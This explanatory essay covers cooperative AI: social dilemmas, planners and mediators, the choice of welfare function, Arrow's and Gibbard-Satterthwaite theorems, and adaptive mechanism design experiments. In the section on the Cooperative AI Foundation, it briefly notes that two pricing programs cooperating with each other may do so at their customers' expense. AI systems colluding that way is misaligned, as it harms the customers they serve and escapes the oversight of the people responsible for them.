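# Cooperative AI and group welfare: do planners and mediators serve the people whose choices they shape?

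## What cooperative AI is and who is involved

Cooperative AI is a research field that studies how to use artificial intelligence to help people and machines cooperate when everyone could do better together but each has some reason to hold back. Some of its systems work for a single user who has to deal with other people. Others act on a group by changing the rewards its members face, or by acting, writing and speaking as intermediaries between them. The field took its name around 2020, but its central problem is much older and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

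### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, use these payoffs, with Row's points first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever Column does. Column faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. A player who switches to cooperating while the other still defects drops from 1 point to 0, so neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such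 an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Moving from 1 point each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

Baumann and colleagues separate two motives for defecting: greed, which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator (here 4 minus 3), and fear, which is what a player saves by defecting against a defector (here 1 minus 0). They call a game a social dilemma if greed or fear gives players a reason to defect, even though mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, better than cooperating alone, and better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim (3 points against an average of 2). The two motives call for different remedies. In Stag Hunt, another standard game, players have fear but no greed, so believable reassurance that the other will cooperate may be enough. It isn't enough in the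 Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain of the other's cooperation still gains by defecting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives arms races as a prominent example of a social dilemma, since both states would rather disarm together than arm together, but neither wants to disarm alone.

Changing the game's payoffs can lead players to cooperate. Suppose an outside authority takes 2 points from anyone who defects. A player facing a cooperator now gets 2 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets minus 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, and neither loses points to the authority. This is about as good as an intervention can get, but it relies on an authority that knows the payoffs and wants what the players want.

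### What the field covers

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the field's scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Part of their motive was that AI researchers had put so much effort into games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. Using keywords as a rough proxy, they found that around 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare in real life, where interests mostly overlap in part.

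They sort the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups, each of which addresses a different way cooperation can fail. The first is understanding. If two researchers want to work together and only one has a strong preference about which problem to work on, the other needs to know this, or they may end up on separate problems, which is worse for both. The second is communication, which helps when the players know the payoffs but have more than one stable outcome to settle on. In Stag Hunt, for example, it can be enough to announce a plan and be believed. Neither ability solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant and each would profit from breaking a promise to cooperate. They need the third ability, commitment. If Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column chooses between 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting,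 so it cooperates. The fourth group is institutions, which are the norms, rules and authorities that make the other three possible or change the payoffs directly, as the fine did.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on this work. Someone who takes the individual perspective wants one agent to do well among others, and so tries to make it better at understanding, talking to and making deals with them. Someone who takes the planner perspective looks at the whole population and asks which policies or institutions would improve its results. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, compares this planner to a government. The two perspectives overlap, since an individual may do best by helping to set up an institution, and a planner needs to understand individuals to plan well.

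Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish the field from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match what its users intend. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because one human directs one machine and the human's wishes have priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, in which a solution has to take account of what each of several people wants. Research in the field therefore takes the preferences of the people and machines involved as given and studies how they can benefit one another.

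This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a system that acts on a whole group doesn't fit neatly on either side. It has a horizontal job, to improve things among the people it affects, and a vertical relation to its maker. Even if the vertical problem is completely solved and the system does exactly what its maker intends, whether the group benefits still depends on what the maker intended.

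Dafoe and colleagues leave room for this when they write that the planner pursues "some notion of social welfare", without specifying which notion or who picks it. They consider the problem of improving joint welfare "relatively well defined and unambiguous" once the situation and the agents are fixed, which is right for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Baumann is more doubtful about more realistic cases. One side may see an outcome as fair while the other sees it as exploitation, even when everyone knows all the payoffs, and there may be many cooperative outcomes that divide the gains differently. Combining the welfare of a group's members into a single score requires a welfare function, and there are several to choose from. The field's vocabulary has also been inconsistent. *Cooperative AI*, a newcomer's account on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, criticizes the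 field's contradictory definitions and lists six, all of them phrases from Dafoe and colleagues' paper.

Taking preferences as given seems harmless for an app that needs to know where people want to drive. It is harder to defend for a system that guides a political discussion, where people are supposed to learn and may change their minds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* (2025), a summary of a retreat held by the field's main charity, makes this point about good deliberation. If preferences change during the discussion, it matters a great deal what changed them, and the summary also warns that such systems might influence decisions inappropriately, for instance through biases in their training data.

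### A city's drivers

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 drivers cross a river every morning. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes one minute for every 50 cars on it, so it takes 10 minutes with 500 cars and 20 minutes with all 1,000. Left to themselves, all the drivers take the bridge, because it is never slower than the ring road, and each trip takes 20 minutes. If a navigation app sends half of them round the ring road, the bridge takes 10 minutes, the average trip falls to 15 minutes, and nobody's trip gets longer.

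The drivers are the participants, the people whose choices and outcomes the system shapes. The designer is whoever chooses the app's goal or pays for it and runs it, perhaps a company or the city. When the app picks routes for drivers who have handed that choice over, it is a mediator, a system that stands between participants and acts on their behalf. If it instead set a toll on the bridge and let drivers choose their own routes, it would be a planner, a system that changes the rewards, rules or connections a group faces to change what the group does.

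Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could improve on uncoordinated driving and also give drivers a reason to follow it. In the imaginary city, any driver on the ring road could save almost 10 minutes by ignoring the app and taking the bridge, but if enough drivers do this, everyone's trip takes 20 minutes again. The app needs some way to keep drivers on their assigned routes, such as giving each driver the bridge on alternate days and refusing to route those who cheat.

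A toll maintains this arrangement without policing, but doesn't by itself make drivers better off. To keep 500 cars off the bridge, the toll has to equal the value of 10 minutes of a driver's time. A driver on the bridge then spends 10 minutes driving and pays the equivalent of 10 more. If all drivers value their time alike, those on the bridge and those on the ring road are exactly as well off as before the toll. The value of the 5,000 minutes of driving saved each morning goes to whoever collects the toll. Drivers gain if the city returns the money to them, but not if the company keeps it.

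The toll opens a gap between the designer's interest and the participants', as would a payment from a shopping centre to the company for sending traffic past its doors. A gap can also open between the stated goal and the group's welfare, even when everyone acts in good faith. An app that minimises total driving time does equally well on that measure whether it sends the same 500 people round the ring road every morning for years or rotates them, and it gives a surgeon's minute the same weight as a minute of somebody who is in no hurry. A third gap can open between the group and outsiders. The families who live beside the ring road never installed the app and have no say in its settings, but they now have 500 cars a morning outside their windows. Dafoe and colleagues raise this third gap when they list exclusion, collusion and coercion as possible downsides of the field.

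Keeping the three separate is useful because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. An app could be completely honest with its drivers and serve them very well on average, yet still make traffic on the ring road much worse.

### Institutions and money

Two research agendas appeared in 2020. Clifton's, published in January by the Center on Long-Term Risk, was about preventing catastrophic conflict, extortion and similar failures among very advanced AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues finished theirs in December for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It was much broader and included tools that help people cooperate with each other. The research programme covered planners and mediators from the beginning. The workshop's statement of aims, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) still publishes, lists "improved mechanism design and mediation"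 among the central questions. Mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. The political scientist James Fearon gave a keynote on the difference between game play and game design. Dafoe and colleagues report his conjecture that design is harder and more important.

The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in May 2021, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant, $500,000, went to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on game theory for autonomous AI agents, and the Swiss funder added $3 million.

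In *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected and that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve". It now describes its mission partly as making sure that people can understand and control how far AI systems cooperate. This change of emphasis from improving cooperation is reasonable, because two pricing programs that cooperate with each other may do so at their customers' expense.

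On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the largest recent sum, a fund of up to $10 million. The fund reflects the same worry and will support research on what happens when millions of AI agents, built by different organisations, negotiate and trade with one another. Google DeepMind announced it together with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, with support from Google's charitable arm. Researchers could apply for grants of up to $1 million, and the funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026. The four priority areas are test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and methods of oversight. None of these is about helping people reach agreement, for which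 the Cooperative AI Foundation has a separate funding area, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*.

DeepMind has a large role in cooperative AI. Seven of the 2020 agenda's eight authors worked there, and the company is now among the funders. A company that builds AI systems is also likely to design planners and mediators, so it has a stake in any answer to the question of whose interests they serve, though this doesn't make the research wrong.

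People who work on these tools have more practical doubts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes an August 2026 workshop on AI and democracy where 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements. The prediction that won the widest agreement was that most of today's tools for AI-assisted cooperation will fail when they face the incentives of actual politics. The vote is weak evidence about the future, but the participants were not hostile outsiders.

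## Stating a group's welfare as a goal for a machine

Researchers train many planners with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that raise its score. If the program acts on a group, the score has to measure how well the whole group is doing. A navigation app could minimise total driving time, the longest trip, or the number of late arrivals, and each goal would give the same 1,000 drivers different routes. Dafoe and colleagues ask what congestion charge would "maximize human welfare". Answering that requires first choosing a welfare function, which is a rule for scoring the welfare of the whole group.

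### Three formulas and a vote

Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the welfare of the n people in a group. These are the main welfare functions:

- Utilitarian: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, the sum.
- Maximin: the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ.
- Nash: (w₁ − d₁) × (w₂ − d₂) × … × (wₙ − dₙ), the product of gains, where each d is a baseline, usually what that person would get without an agreement.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models behave in small games, traces the sum to the economist John Harsanyi, the minimum to the philosopher John Rawls and the product to the mathematician John Nash. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of ending up as any member of a society would choose the society with the highest average welfare, which for a group of fixed size also has the highest sum. Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would refuse that gamble and make the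 worst place as good as possible. He applied this rule to "primary goods", such as income and rights, and not to welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out. Nash asked what two rational bargainers would agree on, not what would be just, and derived the product from a few conditions on the answer.

Majority vote needs less information because people only have to rank the options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it, and breaks any tie in its favour. Majority rule gives everyone's vote the same weight, however much they have at stake.

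Suppose three people, Ida, Joe and Kim, have to choose between options A, B and C, and all their baselines are zero:

| Option | Ida | Joe | Kim | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 1 | **22** | 1 | 108 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 3 | **189** |

A has the highest sum, B the highest minimum and C the highest product. A also wins the vote, since Ida and Joe both rank it first. Looking for Pareto improvements doesn't narrow the choice, because every move from one option to another makes somebody worse off.

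The formulas give different results because they make different assumptions about when one person's gain makes up for another's loss. The sum counts a point the same whoever gets it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a population in which half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0, which scores the same as one in which everybody has 0.5. Under maximin, no gain for Ida and Joe, however large, justifies taking a hundredth of a point from a worse-off Kim. The product compares proportional changes, so doubling Ida's gain makes up for halving Kim's. With baselines at zero, a single person at zero brings both the product and the minimum to zero, whatever happens to everyone else.

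*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training chat assistants, draws on a family of formulas that includes these three and others. For n people, the(ir) general form is ((w₁^ρ + … + wₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1 this is the average. As ρ approaches 0 it ranks options as the product does, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For Ida, Joe and Kim, A narrowly ranks first at ρ = 0.5, C at 0 and at −1, and B at −2. The designer can get any of the three options by changing ρ, but can't work out what ρ should be by measuring anything about the three people.

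Many designers add a measure of inequality instead. The usual one is the Gini coefficient, which *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines as the sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all ordered pairs of people, divided by 2n² times the mean. It is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 in a large group where one person has everything (with three people it can't exceed two thirds). Option A has a Gini coefficient of 0.33, C of 0.21 and B of 0. The coefficient measures only inequality, so it is the same for three people with 1 point each as for three people with 5 each. Designers therefore combine it with a total, as the makers of the AI Economist, a planner that sets taxes in a simulated economy, did with output. The total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient is 14.7 for A and exactly 15 for both B and C. With three people, this score equals 5/3 of the lowest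 number, plus the middle one, plus 1/3 of the highest. A designer who adopts the formula therefore counts an extra point for the poorest person five times as much as one for the richest.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

If all of Kim's numbers are multiplied by ten, Kim gets 10 from A, 50 from B and 30 from C. The sums become 31, 60 and 46, so B is best. The minimums become 9, 5 and 7, so A is best. The products are all ten times larger, so C stays ahead, and nobody's vote changes.

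The sum and the minimum should change if Kim really does have ten times as much to gain or lose, but not if Kim's life is the same and Kim simply answers on a scale that runs to 50 where Ida's runs to 12. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) criticises the standard framework of welfare economics for not distinguishing a real change in well-being from a change of measuring scale. A planner that asks participants to rate outcomes from 0 to 100 has the same difficulty with every answer it collects.

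The formulas differ in what they require a designer to compare between people. The sum requires comparing gains and losses, so that a point for Kim is as big as a point for Ida. Maximin requires only comparing levels to know who is worst off. The product requires neither, which is its main attraction, but it depends on the baselines. Suppose Kim would be at −2 without an agreement instead of 0. Kim's gains are then 3, 7 and 5, the products become 324 for A, 175 for B and 315 for C, and the group gets A, the option Kim likes least. Kim does worse because Kim's fallback was worse. That is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, but much less attractive as a standard of fairness.

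Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Rules that use only people's rankings of the options avoid such comparisons, but they also leave out how well off each person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a transfer of money from Peter to Paul in two cases, one where Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and one where Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so a rule that uses only their rankings must treat the two transfers alike.

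If welfare is a private feeling, nobody can compare Kim's with Ida's. Comparison is easier if welfare is income, health or the range of things a person is able to do. A popular shortcut is to score everyone's best option as 1 and their worst as 0. This removes the times-ten problem, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it would treat someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal.

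### Arrow's theorem

A designer who distrusts such comparisons may prefer to collect only rankings. Majority voting then works for two options but can fail to produce a winner with three. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The group has no best option, because for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

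Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take every person's ranking of the options, ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. He set five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
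- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends, as far as preferences go, only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.

The theorem states that for a finite group of two or more people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

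More data or a better algorithm won't help a machine planner here, because no such rule exists. But the theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options, or to rules that use more than rankings. Some sets of preferences also cause no trouble. Ida, Joe and Kim's rankings, for example, give a clear majority order of A, C, B. A group can also give up one of the theorem's conditions, which Arrow called "value judgments".

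A planner might also learn everyone's preferences first and then choose a rule. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a related approach, in which the rule has to make sense for one set of preferences at a time and needn't be consistent across sets. Choosing the rule last lets a designer who has seen the table above get A, B or C by picking the formula that produces it, and then describe the result as what the group's welfare required.

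### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, observes that a group that only needs to pick something can do without a complete ranking, so perhaps Arrow asked for too much. Picking a single winner has another difficulty, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If a rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, always returns exactly one winner, allows at least three different options to win, and has no dictator, meaning nobody who always gets their favourite among the possible winners, then for some combination of rankings a person can get a result they prefer by submitting a false one. Such a rule can't be strategy-proof, the strong form of incentive compatibility in which honesty is best whatever the others report.

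The Borda count shows how this happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four options, and an option gets 4 points for each first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last. Six people rank them x, z, w, y. Eight rank them z, x, y, w. One voter, whom we can call Vera, ranks them y, x, z, w. Option z wins with 52 points to x's 51. If Vera instead submits x, y, w, z, then x wins with 52 points to z's 51, which she prefers. The Borda count also violates Arrow's independence condition here, since the winner changes although nobody has changed their order of x and z. Vera's change makes x win even though eight of the fifteen people prefer z to x.

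The theorem doesn't show that people will lie often, or successfully. Vera has to know how the others will vote, and for some voting rules the best lie is very hard to compute. That difficulty is less reassuring if participants have AI assistants to do the computing. As Shah states it in lecture notes for a University of Toronto course, the theorem covers only deterministic rules. Drawing one ballot at random and following it gives nobody a reason to lie, though few groups would want to settle important matters that way.

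Machine planners often infer preferences from behaviour rather than votes, but people can still manipulate them. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design*, a review mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, that people who know their behaviour will train a system may change it to sway the result.

### Ways round the theorems

Suppose a group is choosing a bridge toll, and each driver likes a toll less the further it is from their ideal, in either direction. These preferences are single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters never produces a cycle, and that the median voter's ideal wins. Choosing the median is also strategy-proof. If the median is £2, a driver who wants £3 can't raise it by claiming to want £10, because they are already above the median. This works less well when the question has several dimensions,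 such as how high the toll should be and who should get the money. Discussion may help by getting people to see an issue along one line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experimental evidence as consistent with this but incomplete.

Payments can also remove the incentive to lie. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth £10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is £7, the bidder pays £7 whether they bid £10 or £20. If the best rival bid is £12, bidding £20 wins the item at a loss of £2. An honest bid is never worse for the bidder than a false one. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, whose theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, because here everyone would rather pay less. But the auction measures how much people want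 something by what they will pay, and a poor person with an urgent need may bid less than a rich person with a whim. Payments can also leave a surplus and, as with the bridge toll, the group's gain depends on who keeps it.

The remaining route is to collect cardinal information, meaning numbers that show how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the numbers don't help unless they are comparable between people. The same is true of grades such as "good" and "poor". Ranking options by their median grade meets suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions, but the ranking means little if Kim's "good" is Ida's "poor". This route therefore runs into the times-ten problem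 again. The designers of most planners still take it, because they write numbers into the score from the start.

### What people choose, what they want and what is good for them

So far the numbers in the table have stood for welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes. In practice, a planner has to estimate welfare from other information. Suppose a driver takes the bridge every morning but says in a survey that they would rather cycle. They would avoid the bridge altogether if they knew what its fumes did to their asthma. The driver's choices, stated preferences and informed preferences all differ, and what would be best for them may differ from all three.

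In a social dilemma, people's choices are an especially poor guide to what they value. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose to defect, but neither wants the result. A planner that inferred their values from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they were satisfied with the outcome. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a system that only imitates individuals will copy their oversights instead of serving their actual interests.

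There are good reasons to rely on people's stated preferences. People usually know their own circumstances better than a designer does, and they have a claim to run their own lives, even badly. They can also check and correct a record of what they told a system, which they can't do if the system relies on a theory of what is good for them.

People's preferences can rest on factual mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A mediator that arranged the duel would be respecting a unanimous preference. Harsanyi's answer was to count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This handles the duel well, but nobody can observe such preferences, so a planner has to guess them, and the designer's own opinions can easily influence the guess.

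Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a deeper objection, that people who have long been poor or oppressed often learn to want only what they can expect to get. One of Sen's examples is a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine there began, in which many widowers but hardly any widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were the more deprived group. Nussbaum wrote of malnourished women in rural India who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with. Preferences like these can badly mislead a planner. If Kim has adapted to hardship and reports ten times the contentment that others would in the same position, maximin, which is meant to help the worst off, selects A, the option that gives Kim least.

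One reply is that not all adaptation is harmful. Most people give up hope of becoming opera singers without being worse off, so anyone who raises the objection must say which adaptations are bad, and the answer will rest on somebody's values. The philosopher Serene Khader has developed another reply, that many people who seem to have adapted are making sensible choices among bad options. A woman may defer to her husband because she would otherwise lose her home, and may choose differently once she has her own income. Treating her as unable to judge her own interests insults her when she is already badly off. Nussbaum's own proposal avoids some of these problems, since governments would secure people's ability to be healthy, educated and politically active, and people would be free not to use it.

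These replies weaken the case for overriding people more than they weaken the original observation. Sen's widows are a good reason for a planner to record health and income alongside reported satisfaction, but a much weaker reason to let a machine ignore somebody who says no.

### Choosing the function

Designers often choose a welfare function without noticing. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, then use their choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They tend to treat disagreement between people as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and no limit on the scores the model can assign, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers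 that some love and others hate. It can also score one answer above another that the majority prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also describes this failure. Some developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the model, which Halpern and colleagues point out produces a different voting rule, one that ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

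Researchers may also choose a welfare measure for technical convenience. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* uses the sum of individual welfare because its methods must protect the privacy of each person's data, which is hard if one person's welfare can reduce the whole score to zero. That is a respectable reason for a first study, but it has no bearing on whether the sum is fair.

Leaving the choice to a language model doesn't avoid it either. Shi and colleagues had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models and scored the results by multiplying return on cost by one minus the Gini coefficient. Most of the 20 models favoured output over equality, though threats or temptations in the prompt could shift them towards equality. The models date from 2025 and the recipients had practically no welfare, so the experiment is mainly informative about the score. Shi and colleagues multiplied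 the two measures so that very unequal allocations would score badly. Yet a simple rule that gave tasks to the most productive recipients outscored all 20 models, despite a Gini coefficient of 0.75. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest also outscored them all.

Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who train a system on human preferences must decide whom to sample and which welfare function to use, and that simple majority rule can disenfranchise minorities. However much computing power it has, an optimiser can find the highest-scoring option only after somebody has supplied the function. It can't establish which function is best, because comparing their results requires a standard of good results, which is itself a welfare function. Putting the question to a vote would still require somebody to choose a voting rule. The choice of function is a moral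 one, and it affects Kim most. A flawless optimiser gives Kim 1 point if its designer chose the sum and 5 if its designer chose the minimum.

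## Planners that change rewards to produce cooperation

A fine on every defector is one way to turn the Prisoner's Dilemma around. A planner can get the same result by moving points between the players. Suppose that whenever one player defects and the other cooperates, the planner takes 2 points from the defector and gives them to the cooperator:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
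| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 3 points for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row therefore gets one more point by cooperating whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. When both cooperate, there is no lone defector, so no points change hands, and each player gets 3 points instead of 1. Any transfer of more than 1 point would make cooperating the better choice, while a transfer of half a point would leave both players defecting.

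Anyone who can see the whole table can work out this rule by hand. Research on planners is about programs that find such rules automatically while the participants are also learning.

### Adaptive mechanism design

Baumann and colleagues introduced an early planner of this kind in 2018, using a method they called adaptive mechanism design. The players are simple learning programs. Each has one adjustable number, θ, which sets its probability of cooperating, and it keeps shifting θ in the direction that would raise its own expected points. After seeing what the players did, the planner adds a reward or a penalty to each player's points. The planner tries to maximize V, the sum of the players' original points. V excludes the added rewards and penalties, so the planner can't raise it just by handing out points.

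This makes the planner's task hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. A payment has no immediate effect on V and can only change what the players learn to do next. The planner therefore looks one step ahead:

1. It observes the players' actions and works out how its payments affect each player's incentives.
2. It predicts how each player will adjust θ in response.
3. It estimates what those adjustments would do to V.
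4. It changes its payment rule in the direction that raises V fastest.

In symbols, the planner's update is:

Δθₚ = ηₚ × Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

θₚ stands for the numbers that define the payment rule, and Δθₚ is the planner's change to them. The step sizes ηₚ and ηᵢ set how far the planner and player i move in one update. Vᵢᵖ is the payment player i can expect from the planner, and ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ is the push it gives player i's behaviour. The ∇ₚ measures how that push would change if the planner altered its rule. The last term, ∇ᵢV, measures how the group's total would change if player i changed its behaviour. The ᵀ lets the two terms be multiplied, and Σᵢ adds the results for all players. The planner therefore strengthens payments that push players in a direction that helps the group and weakens those that push them the other way.

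In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 1 − p + 3q points and the two players' expected total is 2 + 2p + 2q. When Row cooperates, Row loses 1 point and Column gains 3, so the total rises by 2. Suppose the planner gives a player b extra points for cooperating, with b starting at zero. A larger b would push Row towards cooperating, which would raise the total, so the planner's update increases b. Row keeps learning to defect until b passes 1, then starts learning to cooperate.

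A planner with no limit on its payments can easily give every player an interest in the group's total by paying each one whatever the others earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the planner then pays out 6 points a round even when both players cooperate. Baumann and colleagues capped each payment or penalty at 3 points and deducted a small amount from the planner's score for using them.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three games that give each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These payoffs are 2 and 0 in Stag Hunt, and 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, where players have greed but no fear. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes and began with each player cooperating a quarter of the time. The table gives the chance of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged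 over ten runs, with the players' combined points (at most 6) in brackets where reported.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% (2.0) | 3.7% (5.4) | 0.004% (2.0) |
| With the planner | 98.7% (6.0) | 99.0% (6.0) | 99.1% (6.0) |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% (2.6) | 53.8% (5.7) | 99.6% (6.0) |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |

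Once the planner is removed, cooperation survives in Stag Hunt but collapses in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can again gain by defecting against a cooperator. Stag Hunt players don't have this temptation ("greed"), only the fear that others will defect.

In Chicken, the planner raises mutual cooperation from 3.7% to 99% but raises the players' total payoff by only about 10%. Without a planner, usually one player cooperates and the other defects, which gives them 5.5 points between them, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. Moving to mutual cooperation cuts the defector's payoff from 3.5 points to 3. Unless the planner makes up the difference, the change isn't a Pareto improvement, and it breaks the participation constraint, the condition that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out.

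The redistribution result for Stag Hunt averages successful and failed runs. The standard deviation was 45 percentage points, which is what seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best help in Stag Hunt is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which a planner can't do by moving points from one player to the other. Yet the 2-point transfer from the start of this section makes cooperation the better choice in Stag Hunt too. In the failed runs, the planner didn't get the players to such a rule in time.

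The method also produced high cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. But the best results depend on giving the planner the exact relationship between the players' behaviour and their expected points. When it had to estimate this from samples of play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96.0% in Stag Hunt. The average payment per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points. A planner for people would have even less information, because people don't learn by adjusting a single number with a known formula, as these players do.

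### From rewards to penalties

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Later it stopped rewarding players when both cooperated and relied on penalties for defection, because penalties had come to use fewer points than rewards. Both count against the planner's score. Suppose players need an incentive of 1.5 points. When they cooperate 25% of the time, rewarding every act of cooperation uses an average of 0.375 points per player per round, while penalising every defection uses 1.125. At 99% cooperation, rewards use 1.485 points and penalties 0.015. The two use the same number of points at 50% cooperation.

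*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) had already proved a similar result with a different model. An institution divides a fixed budget between rewards for cooperators and fines for defectors, in a large population where strategies with higher payoffs spread. A defector's advantage changes linearly with the share of the budget spent on rewards, so the institution should always spend the whole budget on one or the other. Rewards are best while cooperators are rare, and fines are best once they are common. If the same sum has the same effect either way, the switch comes when half the population cooperates, and it comes earlier if fines work better. The size of the budget doesn't affect the switching point. One of the paper's examples, taken from Pamela Oliver, is an arts fund that needs gifts from 5% of the population. It can reward donors by printing their names in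 a programme, but it would make no sense to punish everyone else.

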